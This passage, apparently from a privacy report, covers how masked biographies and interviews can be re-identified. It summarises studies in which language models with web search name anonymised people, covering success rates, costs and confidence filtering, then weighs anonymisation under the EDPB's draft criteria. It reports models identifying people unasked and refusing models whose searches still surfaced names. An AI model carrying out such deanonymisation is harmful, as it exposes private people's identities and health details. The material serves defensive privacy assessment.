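Many real attackers would start from a list, such as the members of a musicians' union or the entries in an encyclopaedia. Morris and colleagues tested this kind of attack by having their networks choose among Wikipedia profiles. A single success rate does not show how uncertain the attacker was about any one text. In *Conformal Privacy Auditing*, Huang, Haffari and colleagues (2026) propose reporting how many candidates remain plausible after the attack.

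Their method starts with any attacker that gives each candidate a probability. It sorts the candidates from most to least likely and gives each one a score:

s(y) = the total probability of all candidates ranked at or above y

If an attacker gives another conductor 0.5 and Marr 0.3, Marr's score is 0.8. The tester calculates the true person's score for n texts whose subjects are known and sorts these scores from lowest to highest. The threshold q is the score in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the error rate the tester will accept. With 99 texts and α = 0.05, q is the 95th lowest score. For a new text, the tester keeps every candidate whose score is at most q. The resulting set contains the right person with probability at least 1 − α, provided the right person is on the list, the new text is of the same kind as the calibration texts, and the attack has not changed.

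Huang and colleagues applied the method to 500 biographies and a list of 1,000 candidate profiles. Comparing each text directly with the profiles ranked the right person first in 36% of cases. Using a language model to extract identifying clues first raised this to 38% with one model and 42% with another. But to include the right person 95% of the time, the direct comparison had to return a median of 264 names, and the better of the two clue-based attacks a median of 189.

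An owner who published only the 264 would make the biographies look much safer than they are, since the attacker's first guess was right for more than a third of them. The 36% gives no information about the texts on which the attack failed, so a test on biographies should report both figures. The 95% guarantee holds on average over many texts, so a particular person may still be easy to find.

The number of people a masked text could match depends heavily on what the candidate profiles contain. For the European court cases, profiles with only basic metadata left nearly all 1,268 candidates as possible matches, while profiles made of keywords from the cases left only one. Masking the quasi-identifiers as well raised that number only to about four.

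*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, March 2026) reports a narrower test, which shows how few details an attacker needs when the list is short. It revisits the Netflix Prize data, a set of film ratings that Netflix published without its customers' names. In 2008, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed how to match such ratings to people by giving rare films more weight and allowing for small errors in the dates.

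Ko and colleagues drew 1,000 customers at random and gave an attacker a few of one customer's ratings. They changed half of the ratings by a star and shifted the dates by up to three weeks. Given only two ratings, GPT-5 found the right customer 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the classical method.

The 56.0% comes from a version of the classical method that allows for date errors of up to two weeks. Allowing three weeks, which matches the errors the researchers introduced, raises it to 60.2%, so the fairer gap is 19 points. Claude 4.5 reached 53.3%, with large differences between samples. With eight ratings, GPT-5 and the classical method both exceeded 98%. Film ratings are tables, not prose, so the result mainly supports the limited point that two slightly inaccurate facts can be enough to pick one person out of a thousand. Changing Marr's dates by a year or two may not protect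 her from someone with a list of conductors.

### Attackers that search the web

An attacker without a list of candidates can look for them online. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, after removing some identifying details. The participants included 125 scientists, whose interviews became a common test case for re-identification.

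*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) reported the first attack on them in January. A language model picked out 24 interviews in which scientists mentioned published work. A second model with web search looked for matching publications and rated its confidence in each. It gave its highest rating in seven cases. Li checked all seven by hand and accepted six, rejecting one because the project still appeared to be unpublished. Some of the six works were theses, which have a single author and so identify the interviewee. For papers with several authors, the match may only show that the interviewee is one of them.

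Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (February 2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues ran a similar attack on 33 of the scientists. Their system named 11, and the researchers judged 9 of those names to be correct. Neither result could be checked against known identities, because nobody outside Anthropic can confirm who the interviewees were.

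To have known identities to check against, Lermen and colleagues chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their own LinkedIn pages. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and usernames, and asked a model with web search to find the person. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, a recall of 67% and a precision of 90%. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

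In a larger test without web search, a system that compared Hacker News accounts with a fixed set of LinkedIn profiles found 45.1% of the matches at 99% precision, compared with 0.1% for a classical method. Automatic comparison of the summaries alone found 4.4%, so most of the gain came from having a model reason about the best candidates.

People who link to their own LinkedIn page are not trying to hide, so the 67% probably overstates how many careful users the attack would identify. Lermen and colleagues argue that the rate of wrong names should still hold for other people, because an ordinary profile would not make a cautious attacker guess more recklessly.

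Ko and colleagues tested search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006 without users' names. They chose 40 histories with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests, and a model with web search identified 10 people whom the researchers could confirm from public sources. Because the researchers picked promising cases, this result does not show how often users in the full release could be identified.

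They also tested whether a model might identify someone without being asked. They gave models an ordinary analysis task with two overlapping sources, one anonymised and one named. Claude 4.5 named the right person in 16 of 20 cases. When the researchers asked directly for the identity, GPT-5 succeeded in 19 of 20. This supports the EDPB's warning about accidental identification. Someone who asks a model to compare masked biographies with a list of concert programmes may get Marr's name without wanting it.

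### Fifteen attackers and 822 synthetic interviews

*AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, October 2026) describes a test that combines known identities with web search. It covers 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum and linked to a web page about themselves. A language model extracted facts from those pages, and a second model wrote a fictional interview with each person about using AI at work that alludes to some of the facts. Human reviewers then removed any remaining names and other direct identifiers. Thirty evaluators who read a mixture of these interviews and real ones told them apart 49.3% of the time, which is about chance.

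Wen and Li ran fifteen attackers, each a model with particular settings. Attackers with web access could make up to ten searches, and Wen and Li removed any results that came from the forum where the subjects had introduced themselves. The five best attackers each identified between 47.0% and 48.3% of the subjects. Two of the five, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, have published weights, so anyone can run them without the safeguards a commercial provider might apply.

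The risk of identification remained considerable without web search. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash still named between 15% and 28% of the subjects from what they had learned in training, while the small GPT-4.1 Mini named 2.8%. Attackers that could search had the most difficulty finding a page with the subject's name. When the name appeared in their search results, they identified the person in 91% of cases, but even the best attacker's searches returned the name for only 53% of the interviews.

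A real attacker would not need to check every answer, because the models' own confidence ratings helped separate right names from wrong ones. For the six strongest attackers with web search, between 18% and 45% of all proposed names were right, compared with 89% to 97% of those rated as high or very high confidence. Keeping only the names with these ratings retained between 17% and 92% of the correct identifications, depending on the model.

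Confidence ratings do not mean the same thing in every model. Without web search, Kimi K3 gave confident answers for 12% of the interviews instead of 39%, but those answers were still more than 93% accurate. DeepSeek-V4 Flash became overconfident, and only 55% of the names it rated very high in confidence were right, down from 99% with search. A tester has to check each model's ratings against known answers before relying on them.

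Refusals can also mislead a tester. When Wen and Li told the models not to identify anyone, two attackers gave no correct names. But the search results of one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, contained the subject's name for 62% of the interviews. Across all attackers, 58% of the answers that withheld a name still described the person's distinguishing details. A tester who recorded only final answers would count these people as safe, although anyone could get their names from a more compliant model. The test should therefore log refusals separately and examine the searches as well as the answers.

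### Masking and false details under attack

Wen and Li then tested whether treating the text would stop the attackers. They chose 143 interviews at random from those that at least one of twelve attackers had already identified, with a mixture of easy and difficult cases. They treated the text in several ways and ran the twelve attackers again:

| Treatment | Characters changed | Average accuracy of the twelve attackers |
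|---|---|---|
| No further treatment | 0% | 75.1% |
| Presidio masking | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Presidio masking and paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Masking passages that a trained model flagged as risky | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| Plausible false details | 0.85% | 34.2% |

After Presidio had masked the named entities, at least one of the twelve attackers still identified 85.3% of the people in the sample. This figure does not apply to all 822 interviews, because the sample included only interviews on which at least one attacker had already succeeded, and there were 506 of those. Kimi K3 alone also identified 85.3% after masking, so either the other eleven attackers identified nobody it had missed, or the combined figure is too low.

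Masking had little effect partly because the reviewers had already removed most direct identifiers, leaving Presidio little to find. The remaining clues were ordinary phrases, such as a job description combined with a project and a period of time. Presidio would change a much larger share of a raw biography, which contains many more names and dates, but it would still leave clues of this kind, as Marr's masked text shows.

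Wen and Li trained the small model in the table using the attacks. A larger model read the attackers' searches and some of their reasoning, and marked the passages that had revealed people's identities. The small model learned from these marks to flag similar passages in new texts. It worked much better than masking by type, but Wen and Li tested it only on interviews from the same collection.

Replacing true details with false ones was the most effective treatment of the text. A language model replaced the facts it could match to the person's known attributes with plausible alternatives, and none of the twelve attackers could identify the person in 44 of the 143 interviews. At least one attacker could still identify the person in each of the other 99. In some of these, the model had left another passage about the same fact unchanged. In others, the attacker noticed the contradictions but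 dismissed them as transcription errors, because the rest of the interview still pointed to the same person. Changing Marr's dates and town while leaving in the epilepsy and the music school could fail for the same reason.

False details may also lead readers to suspect the wrong person. In the main experiment, when attackers had the right name in their search results but settled on another answer, they named a specific wrong person 82% of the time. Tests that count only correct identifications miss this harm. If a reader took Marr's altered biography to describe a different conductor, they might wrongly attribute the medical history in it to that conductor.

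### Synthetic subjects and real ones

The rates of 47% and 48% are high partly because Wen and Li chose only people who had sought public attention and had a web page about themselves, and the interviews drew on those pages. They warn against reading the results as estimates for the general population. Even within this group, identification rates varied by occupation. On average, the fifteen attackers confidently and correctly named 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors, who share their film credits with large casts. The best attacker confidently and correctly named 8 of the 23 musicians.

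Wen and Li also tried to identify the people in all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews. A model first gave a confident answer for 124 of them, but in 60 cases it had found the dataset itself, and in three it had found a business. The researchers repeated the search for the other 61, and reran the 60 to see whether any led to a person. They accepted a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs. 43 interviews, or 3.4% of the total, met this standard.

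Some of the 43 matches may be wrong, because a model can make the same mistake several times and nobody outside Anthropic has the true names. The figure could also be too low, since the researchers used the relatively small GPT-5.4-mini for nearly all of this work and discarded inconsistent results. The figure is still a better guide than 48% to the risk for ordinary employees who talk about their jobs. In a collection of biographies, a rate of 3.4% would expose about 340 people in 10,000, but no experiment has shown that the rate carries over from interviews to biographies.

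### Testing a collection of biographies

Biographies consist of facts about a person's life, which raises the risk of identification compared with these test texts. An interview about AI mentions such facts only in passing, and nearly half of the facts that Wen and Li collected about their subjects never appeared in the interviews. However, provincial musicians leave fewer traces online than professors or the celebrities in the early experiments, which lowers the risk. The human readers of the Textwash descriptions could almost never name lesser-known people.

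Whether the original biography has been published often makes the biggest difference to whether its subject can be identified. Most researchers remove the source of a text from the test to compare attackers more cleanly. Kleinberg and colleagues did this by commissioning new descriptions, and Wen and Li by filtering out the forum. An owner who collected biographies from the web cannot assume that a reader will ignore the source. Marr's masked biography keeps fifteen consecutive words of the original, from "left her post" to "music school", and anyone could search for them. The owner should therefore run the attack once with the original available and once with it blocked. The first run measures the present risk, and the second measures the risk that would remain if the original went offline or had never been public.

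Rewriting the sentences would defeat a search for the exact words, but a model trained on the original may identify the person without searching. To test how much the models have memorised, the owner can turn off web access and compare how often the attacker identifies people from published biographies and from unpublished ones in the same archive. If it names many more of the people with published biographies, memorisation is the most likely explanation, unless those people are also better known. Biographies that appeared after a model's training ended are a useful check, because the model cannot have been trained on them.

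At the prices Lermen and colleagues paid, testing 500 biographies with one attacker would cost between $500 and $2,000. As with redaction, running the model on the owner's computers avoids disclosing the texts to another company. The results soon go out of date. On Wen and Li's sample of 143 interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini from April 2025 identified 42% of the subjects with web search, and GPT-5.6 Terra from July 2026 identified 95% at its highest setting. The older model is also smaller, which may explain part of the difference.

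None of these experiments included an attacker who knew the subjects personally, as Marr's former players know her. The owner can test this by asking a few musicians from the region to read a sample of masked biographies and write down any names that come to mind. The musicians would need to agree to confidentiality terms and keep no copies, since the texts they recognise are personal data.

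## Judging one masked biography against the three EU criteria

A re-identification test identifies the people an attacker managed to name. It doesn't settle the legal status of the texts on which every attacker failed, which the owner of a collection also has to assess. The EDPB's draft guidelines set out a method for this. The EDPB had not published a final version by early December 2026, so the details may still change.

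### What changed since 2014

The method rests on three criteria from the Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 05/2014 on Anonymisation Techniques* (2014). The EDPB replaced the Working Party when the GDPR took effect. The Working Party held that effective anonymisation prevents anyone from singling out an individual in a dataset, linking two records about the same person, or inferring any information from the dataset. The result also had to be as permanent as erasure.

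The Working Party held that if an organisation removed travellers' names from its records of individual journeys and passed the records on, they remained personal data for every recipient as long as the organisation or anyone else still had the raw data. To produce anonymous data, the organisation had to delete the raw records and release only general statistics, for example that a route carried 160% more passengers on Mondays than on Tuesdays. Many consultants concluded that anonymisation always required both aggregating the data and destroying the originals. On that reading, Ilse Marr's masked biography could not be anonymous for anyone while a copy of the original survived.

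The EDPB kept the criteria but abandoned that conclusion. Under the relative approach, text can be anonymous for a recipient even though the sender still has the originals. The third criterion is also narrower, because hardly any useful dataset would pass a ban on all inference. Failing a criterion now leads to further analysis but does not by itself make a text personal data.

According to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the new guidelines will replace the 2014 opinion once final. An owner who found a collection anonymous under the old opinion does not have to repeat the assessment, though the EDPB recommends rechecking from time to time.

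### Assessing all readers together or one by one

The owner can start by applying the criteria under the simplified approach, which ignores differences between readers. If nobody could identify Marr even in theory, the text is anonymous and the assessment ends. If somebody could, the owner can either treat the text as personal data or move on to the contextual approach, in which it examines each relevant entity's means of identification separately.

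An owner using the contextual approach may overlook a reader, such as a retired violinist who now works for the research partner. The simplified approach is cautious, so the EDPB does not treat failing it as proof that a controller broke the law. If Marr complained to an authority, she would have to show more than that someone could in theory recognise her.

*The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, suggests starting with the simplified approach when the information is sensitive or its owner cannot be sure what recipients are capable of. Both conditions hold for biographies that mention illnesses and are meant for publication.

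The EDPB's longest example of the contextual approach is a research institute that holds a table of patients' sex, year of birth, shortened postcode and diagnosis. The institute has deleted the original data, restricted access and blocked copying. It still assumes that the table may leak, so it counts hackers and accidental recipients among the relevant entities. To find a patient in the table, a reader would have to know those personal details and that the patient was included. Friends and relatives might know both, but the institute considers it extremely unlikely that a leaked copy would reach them.

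A biography collection rarely has that second layer of protection. Concert archives and encyclopaedias usually publish a list of the people they cover, so anyone can find out that Marr is included.

### The three criteria

**No Record Isolation.** A dataset meets this criterion if it contains no unique combination of attribute values relating to a single individual. The owner can generally test this from the dataset alone. PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part framework for ad data* (2026) describes the EDPB's example of five patients listed by sex, date of birth, postcode and autoimmune disease. The table fails because every combination occurs only once.

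The more details a record contains, the more likely it is to be unique, and even a short biography contains many. Marr's masked biography is probably the only one in its collection about a woman who conducted, left after treatment for epilepsy and now teaches at a music school.

**No Linkage.** According to the law firm William Fry's *The EDPB's Anonymisation Standard*, data meet this criterion if nobody can link a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to a record about the same individual in another dataset. In an example reported by PPC Land, a board-game shop removes names and contact details from its purchase records. Some customers list the games they own on a public website, and if the shop finds records there that match its own, its data fail the criterion.

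The criterion is easiest to meet when nobody has recorded the information anywhere else. The EDPB gives the example of answers to an opinion survey that contain no demographic details. Biographies are nearly the opposite, because biographers compile them from concert programmes, newspapers and earlier biographies.

**No Inference.** The data meet this criterion if nobody can draw a specific and meaningful inference from them. An inference is specific if it relates to a single identified or identifiable person. It is meaningful if using it is liable to affect that person's rights and interests, and if it depends on the data under assessment, so that nobody could have reached it from general knowledge or information about the population at large.

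In one of the EDPB's examples, a bank learns from old loan records that people with certain attributes tend to default, and predicts that a new applicant will too. The prediction is personal data about the applicant, but it does not make the old records personal data, because the applicant was never in them. Similarly, somebody who reads a thousand masked biographies may notice that retired conductors often teach, and guess that a retired conductor next door will do the same. The guess is about an identifiable neighbour, but it does not make the biographies personal data, because it comes from a general pattern.

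The EDPB offers a way to tell the two kinds of inference apart. Suppose the same method masks two collections, the original and a copy with everything about Marr removed. If a reader can infer equally well from both masked collections that Marr has epilepsy, the inference comes from the population. If the reader can infer it only from the masked original, the inference depends on Marr's data.

An owner can run this comparison by masking the collection twice, once without Marr, and giving both versions to the same attacker. The version without her must also leave out any pupil's biography that mentions her. Without her biography, the attacker would have no more reason to think she has epilepsy than to think anyone else does.

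### Narrowing 500 women to one

Suppose a reader assumes that "the town's music school" is in the town where Marr conducted, and looks for women who fit the masked biography. The figures below are invented.

| Details the reader has used | Women who fit (invented) | Chance that a random guess among them is right |
|---|---|---|
| Conducted a professional orchestra | 500 | 0.2% |
| Later taught in the same town | 40 | 2.5% |
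| Stopped conducting for health reasons | 3 | 33% |
| A newspaper reported that she had epilepsy | 1 | 100% |

The text fails No Record Isolation because it is unique within its collection. The owner must then find out whether anyone can use that uniqueness to single out the person it describes. Sometimes nobody can, as in an EDPB example reported by PPC Land of a cinema survey with thirty free-text questions. Almost every set of answers is unique, but nothing in the answers leads to an identifiable person, so the survey can still be anonymous.

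With 500 or 40 candidates, the reader cannot confidently link the biography to a named woman, so it still meets No Linkage. It also meets No Inference, because the reader cannot tell which of the women had epilepsy. But 40 names are few enough to look up one by one, so the owner should not treat this result as stable.

With three candidates, the answer is less clear. The EDPB gives no figure for "high likelihood", but a one-in-three chance probably falls short. In one of its examples, somebody uses a dataset to estimate the salaries of everyone at a big organisation. Only one estimate is reliable, and nobody can tell which one, so the technique does not violate No Inference. By the same logic, a reader who knows only that one of three women had epilepsy has not identified anyone. The analogy is imperfect, because an agent looking for a guest conductor could avoid all three.

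A reader who knows the women may also be able to rule some out. A former colleague who knows that one of the three injured her hand and another lost her hearing can conclude that the biography is about Marr. For this colleague, the text fails both No Linkage and No Inference, even if no newspaper ever mentioned Marr's illness. This is the most harmful outcome in the example, because the colleague learns a diagnosis that Marr may have kept private.

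A stranger needs the newspaper report to narrow three candidates to one. The text therefore fails No Linkage, and the EDPB requires the owner to check whether the linked data identify the person. They do, because the newspaper names Marr. If the linked source had contained no name or other identifying details, the owner would have had to test the combined information against all three criteria again, and it could still have been anonymous.

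The stranger already knew about the epilepsy from the newspaper, so they did not infer it from the biography. The biography is still personal data for the stranger, because it now relates to a woman the stranger can name.

A failure of No Inference is the hardest for the owner to dispute, because the inference by definition concerns an identifiable person and depends on that person's data. The owner can still dispute who could draw it. The EDPB gives the example of a company whose published salary totals reveal one engineer's pay to anyone who has also seen an internal report. The totals fail the criterion only for people who can obtain the report. Marr's biography likewise fails for readers who know why the other two women left, but an institute whose staff cannot find out may be able to treat it as anonymous.

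The ordinary details do more to identify Marr than the diagnosis does. The teaching job reduces the number of candidates by a factor of 12.5 and the health reasons reduce it by about 13, while the word "epilepsy" reduces it only from three to one. An owner who deletes only the diagnosis protects Marr's medical privacy but does little to hide her identity.

A researcher would once have needed weeks to compile a list of 500 conductors and check where each of them taught. The EDPB expects AI agents to reduce the time needed to gather and combine public information from many sources, so the owner cannot rely on the effort involved to deter readers.

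The assessment also has to cover Jonas Reed, because a reader who knows that the biography is about Marr can identify him from a programme note that names her teacher.

### Removing the illness and generalising the career

The obvious first change is to remove the health clause:

> [PERSON], born in [PLACE] in [YEAR], conducted the [ORGANISATION] from [YEAR] to [YEAR]. She studied under [PERSON] and now teaches at the town's music school.

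A stranger now has 40 candidates instead of one, but people in Marr's town can still tell whom the text describes, because they know of only one former conductor at their music school. They would learn almost nothing about her from this version, so it probably meets the No Inference criterion even for them. But because they can identify her, it is still personal data in any release that may reach them.

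Vaguer wording throughout is not necessarily better. The version with labels for names and vaguer wording for the rest still mentions medical treatment and a birth in the early 1960s. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 120 of the 500 conductors later taught music somewhere, nine of those left after medical treatment, and two of the nine were born in the early 1960s. Each detail is harmless alone, but together they leave two candidates. Hiding the epilepsy is a real gain for Marr, but the text comes close to failing No Linkage.

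To pass comfortably, the owner has to generalise her profession and remove her sex and the details of her career:

> [PERSON 1] worked as a professional musician for many years and now teaches. [PERSON 1] studied under [PERSON 2].

Suppose 20,000 people fit the first half of the first sentence and 6,000 of them later taught. Marr's neighbours probably know several people who fit that description. In a collection about musicians, masking would reduce many other biographies to the same few attributes, so this one no longer stands out. A reader could infer only that musicians often go on to teach, which is general knowledge. The masked text meets all three criteria. If the original was never published, the owner could defend releasing the masked version publicly as anonymous.

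The new version leaves little for a language model to learn from. It has 16 words, counting each label as one, compared with 36 in the original. A model could still learn the form of a brief career summary, but not how biographers date a career, explain why it ended or refer back to a person with a pronoun. It would also see none of the vocabulary of conducting. If the owner treated every biography this way, the training data would include no careers interrupted by illness.

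Some of that loss is legally unnecessary. The inference criterion allows a model to learn that conductors often become teachers and that illness ends some careers, because these are facts about a population. The owner cannot keep these facts in individual biographies without also keeping the details that identify people, but could supply them separately as statistics, which the EDPB considers generally less vulnerable than individual records.

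Statistics about small groups are still risky. In the EDPB's salary example, a company pays its six engineers €550,000 in total, and an internal report shows that five of them earn €480,000 together, so the sixth earns €70,000. Similarly, if a text states that one of three conductors who left for health reasons had epilepsy, a colleague who knows that the other two did not have it can infer that the third did.

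### When the original is online

If Marr's original biography is on the web, a reader can find her name without lists of conductors by searching for the fifteen consecutive words that survive in the masked version. That search alone makes the text fail No Linkage, even if 500 women fit the description.

The contextual approach seldom helps, because almost any reader can use a search engine. Keeping the text on a server without internet access makes copying harder, but an employee can remember a phrase and search for it at home. Taking the original down does not help if web archives or other sites have copies. The EDPB recommends leaving a safety margin in a contextual assessment because readers' capabilities change over time. That margin should also allow for copies the owner does not know about.

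The 16-word version shares almost no wording with the original, so a phrase search would fail. But a reader who knows where the text came from could compare it with every biography on the archive's website. For that reader, the candidates are the people in the archive who fit the description, not all 6,000 musicians who do. If 25 of the published biographies describe musicians who later taught, the reader has 25 candidates, but if only Marr's does, the text is linked to her despite the rewriting. The owner has the archive, so it can count the matching biographies instead of estimating the number.

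| Version | People who fit (invented) | Original never published | Original online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, places, organisations and years masked | 1 | Personal data for colleagues and for anyone who finds the newspaper report | Personal data for anyone with a search engine |
| The same, without the health clause | 40 | Personal data for people in her town, arguably anonymous for strangers | Personal data for anyone with a search engine |
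| Vaguer wording throughout | 2 | Probably personal data for anyone with a list of conductors | Personal data for anyone who compares it with the published biographies |
| Career generalised, health and sex removed | 6,000 | Anonymous | Anonymous only if the published collection contains enough similar lives |

### Objections to the draft

Most of the published criticism comes from practitioners and concerns the effort involved. *Anonymisation After SRB*, in the newsletter digidata, describes the draft as a good legal guide but a poor engineering standard, because it contains the right questions but no procedure that a small company or a hospital could use. The article proposes that a controller who uses recognised methods, documents its re-identification tests and submits to an independent audit should get a presumption, open to challenge, that the data are anonymous for defined recipients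 and purposes.

The EDPB says datasets and methods of attack vary too much for anything but case-by-case assessment, and it offers the simplified approach as the more convenient option. The simplified approach will not save biography owners much work, because almost any biography that is still useful fails it. *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*, a post on the law firm Covington's Inside Privacy blog, also warns that this approach may be overly restrictive.

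A related complaint is that the list of possible attackers is too long. It runs from friends and neighbours to cybercriminals and foreign intelligence agencies, and digidata worries that assessors will plan for the worst attacker they can imagine. The EDPB states that not every perspective matters in every case, and its research institute example excludes the patients' friends and relatives. But the EDPB gives no rule for how much evidence is needed to include or exclude a type of attacker. For a provincial conductor, the relevant attackers are fairly obviously former colleagues rather than intelligence agencies.

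Practitioners also think that the EDPB gives contracts too little weight. Stephenson Harwood expects some organisations to have to revisit existing data flows for this reason. *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Brussels lawyer Peter Craddock accused the EDPB of inconsistency over a letter about the search data that Google must share with rival search engines under the EU's Digital Markets Act. In the letter, the EDPB's chair accepted that contractual measures could complement technical ones in reducing the remaining risk of re-identification (Talus, 2026).

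The two positions are closer than Craddock suggests. The letter covers contracts whose terms the European Commission imposes through a binding legal act, and Talus wrote that the measures might not be sufficient in other circumstances. Even under such an act, contracts could deal only with the risk that remained after technical measures had altered the data. No such act governs a contract between a concert archive and a university, so the archive cannot rely on the letter.

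Craddock's other objection is stronger. The letter requires Google to anonymise only the data of the person searching, while the GDPR still protects anyone that person searches for. Rijo reports that Craddock considers this a questionable reading of the Digital Markets Act. An owner of biographies cannot make this distinction and must protect both Marr and Reed before calling the text anonymous.

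The singling-out criterion was controversial before the draft appeared. The EDPB (2026) reports that, at a stakeholder event in December 2025, some participants wanted it to reconsider the criterion, while others insisted that online identifiers are personal data because companies can use them to target individuals. The draft takes a position between the two, treating a unique record as a warning sign but not as proof that anyone is identifiable.

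Some computer scientists had argued that the 2014 criteria were neither necessary nor effective for judging an anonymisation method, and that regulators should distinguish acceptable inferences from unacceptable ones. The "specific and meaningful" test partly draws this distinction, but it still requires a judgement about what affects a person's interests, and it is easier to apply to a diagnosis than to the name of somebody's teacher.

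Privacy groups such as noyb, EDRi and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties have objected to the SRB judgment and the Digital Omnibus, not to the draft itself. In *Context Is Not a Loophole*, a reply to these groups, digidata argues that if contextual anonymisation becomes too unattractive, controllers will go on processing personal data under more complicated and less transparent arrangements. That is plausible for a hospital that could otherwise send researchers properly anonymised extracts. It is less convincing for biographies, because the version of Marr's text that passes all three criteria is of little use for training, and an owner who wants a more useful version has a reason to judge the risk leniently.

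If Marr complained, an authority could examine the owner's records of the assessment, but she would first have to find out that the collection included her.

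## Judging a whole corpus and keeping the judgment current

A language model trains on a whole collection, so judging Ilse Marr's biography alone is not enough. Under the EDPB's draft, a dataset is anonymous only if the chance of identification is insignificant for every person in it. That chance can vary between people, so a rank-and-file violinist may be much harder to identify than Marr, as long as identifying Marr is unrealistic too. If some people remain identifiable, the owner has to treat the entire dataset as containing personal data unless the owner handles the personal and anonymous parts separately.

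One badly masked biography can therefore bring 99,999 others that identify no one under the GDPR. Without this rule, an owner could mix a few identifiable people into a large body of anonymous text and claim that the GDPR protected none of them.

### Small risks in a large collection

Suppose the owner has masked 100,000 biographies, and each has a 0.1% chance of being identifiable. The expected number of identifiable people is 100,000 × 0.001 = 100. If the risks are independent, the chance that no one is identifiable is 0.999^100,000, which is effectively zero.

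| Chance per biography | Identifiable people expected in 100,000 | Chance that there are none |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | practically 0% |
| 0.1% | 100 | practically 0% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 37% |
| 0.00005% | 0.05 | 95% |

The last column assumes that the risks are independent. At a risk of 0.1% per biography, a collection of about 700 is more likely than not to include somebody identifiable. For the owner to be 95% sure that a collection of 100,000 includes nobody identifiable, the risk per biography would have to be about one in two million.

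In practice, an average risk of 0.1% probably means that about 100 people are easy to find and the rest are almost impossible to find. Re-identification tests support this, since success rates differ widely between occupations and between individuals. The EDPB gives no figure for an insignificant risk, but its test applies person by person, so a low average does not remove the legal problem of those 100 people. An owner's argument that 0.1% is insignificant for each person, however large the collection, would have some force if everyone ran the same small risk.

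The Italian data-protection authority, the Garante, dealt with a similar imbalance in a decision of 23 September 2026. According to Hennis (2026), in *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?*, IQVIA Solutions Italy held health records on a million patients of 800 general practitioners. The company had removed names, given each patient a code and treated the result as anonymous. But doctors had typed identifying details into free-text fields, which the extraction software did not clean. The database therefore contained direct identifiers for 3,370 patients, about one in 300, with health information attached for 3,080 of them.

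The Garante fined IQVIA €7 million. The free text was the most obvious failure, but each patient's code also stayed the same over the years, linking their diagnoses, prescriptions and tests. IQVIA cited a k-anonymity assessment that had rated its database as low risk. The Garante replied that k-anonymity covers only some of the attributes and can leave individuals exposed.

Since IQVIA had assumed that the GDPR did not apply, it also had no adequate legal ground, retention periods or impact assessment. It has 120 days to make the processing comply if it wants to continue, and has reserved the right to appeal. According to Hennis, a dataset counts as personal data if it fails any one of the tests for singling out, linkage and inference, a stricter standard than the EDPB's draft sets.

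### Clues scattered across several texts

A collection can identify somebody even when no single text in it does. In early 2026 the US Justice Department published a large set of records on Jeffrey Epstein after trying to black out his victims' names. According to Michigan Public (2026), some victims' first and last names were left visible in separate documents, which made the victims easy to identify. *Government says it's fixing thousands of documents in Epstein-related files* (Sisak, Neumeister and Marcelo, 2026) reports that journalists repeatedly found a name blacked out in one document and legible in another version of the same file.

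The same can happen to Marr if the redactor masks her name in her own biography but overlooks it in a pupil's, which mentions that "Ilse Marr took up teaching after illness ended her time with the orchestra". A reader with both texts can connect them. Both texts belong to Marr's record, so the owner has to judge them together.

The second pass that catches missed names within one biography can also search the whole collection for every full name found in any of the texts. It should search for a surname alone only in the biography where that surname was found, because a list of 100,000 surnames would include many ordinary words.

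However, the owner should not use the same label for a person throughout the collection. If Marr is [PERSON 4711] in her own biography, in her pupil's and in the history of the orchestra, the label links the clues in all three texts, much as IQVIA's patient codes did. Restarting the numbering in each biography avoids this, but a model can then no longer learn that the teacher in one text is the subject of another.

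### When an attack counts as a success

According to the EDPB, an identification technique can succeed even if it works against only one person in a large dataset. It does not need perfect accuracy, but the result must be close enough, and reliable enough in the circumstances, for somebody to distinguish that person from others and treat them differently.

The EDPB's example of the estimated salaries limits this rule. Only one of the estimates was reliable, and nobody could tell which. Such an attack does not count, because nobody can act on an answer without knowing whether to trust it.

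Whether attackers can tell their good guesses from their bad ones may thus decide the status of the whole corpus. Suppose somebody runs a model with web search over the 100,000 biographies. The model proposes a name for 1,000 of them, gives up on the rest, and marks 150 of its answers as confident. These figures are invented:

| Answers | Number | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All names proposed | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
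| Marked confident | 150 | 135 | 90% |
| Not marked confident | 850 | 65 | 8% |

Without the confidence marks, an attacker who acted on all the names would be wrong four times out of five. With the marks, the attacker can discard 850 names and be right about 135 of the other 150. The attacker could then treat those 135 people differently, so the corpus is not anonymous for anyone who could run the attack. Real models can sort their answers by confidence about as well, as Wen and Li found when they kept only the confident ones.

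The owner can measure the 90% because it has the true names. An attacker doesn't have them, but can test the model on texts about people the attacker already knows and see how often its confident answers are right.

The comparison with salaries also helps the owner less than it seems to. An outsider usually cannot check an estimated salary, but anyone can look up a proposed name and compare the person's career with the biography. Lermen and colleagues rejected two of the names their system proposed for Anthropic's scientists because the transcripts contradicted the academic profiles. An attacker who checks names this way may also find some of the 65 people among the uncertain answers. At ten minutes each, checking 850 names would take about 140 hours, which may be disproportionate for a curious reader but not for a company that can give the job to software.

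The 15 confident but wrong answers do not make the attack a failure, and they may link 15 more people to somebody else's illness or dismissal.

### Why a clean sample proves little

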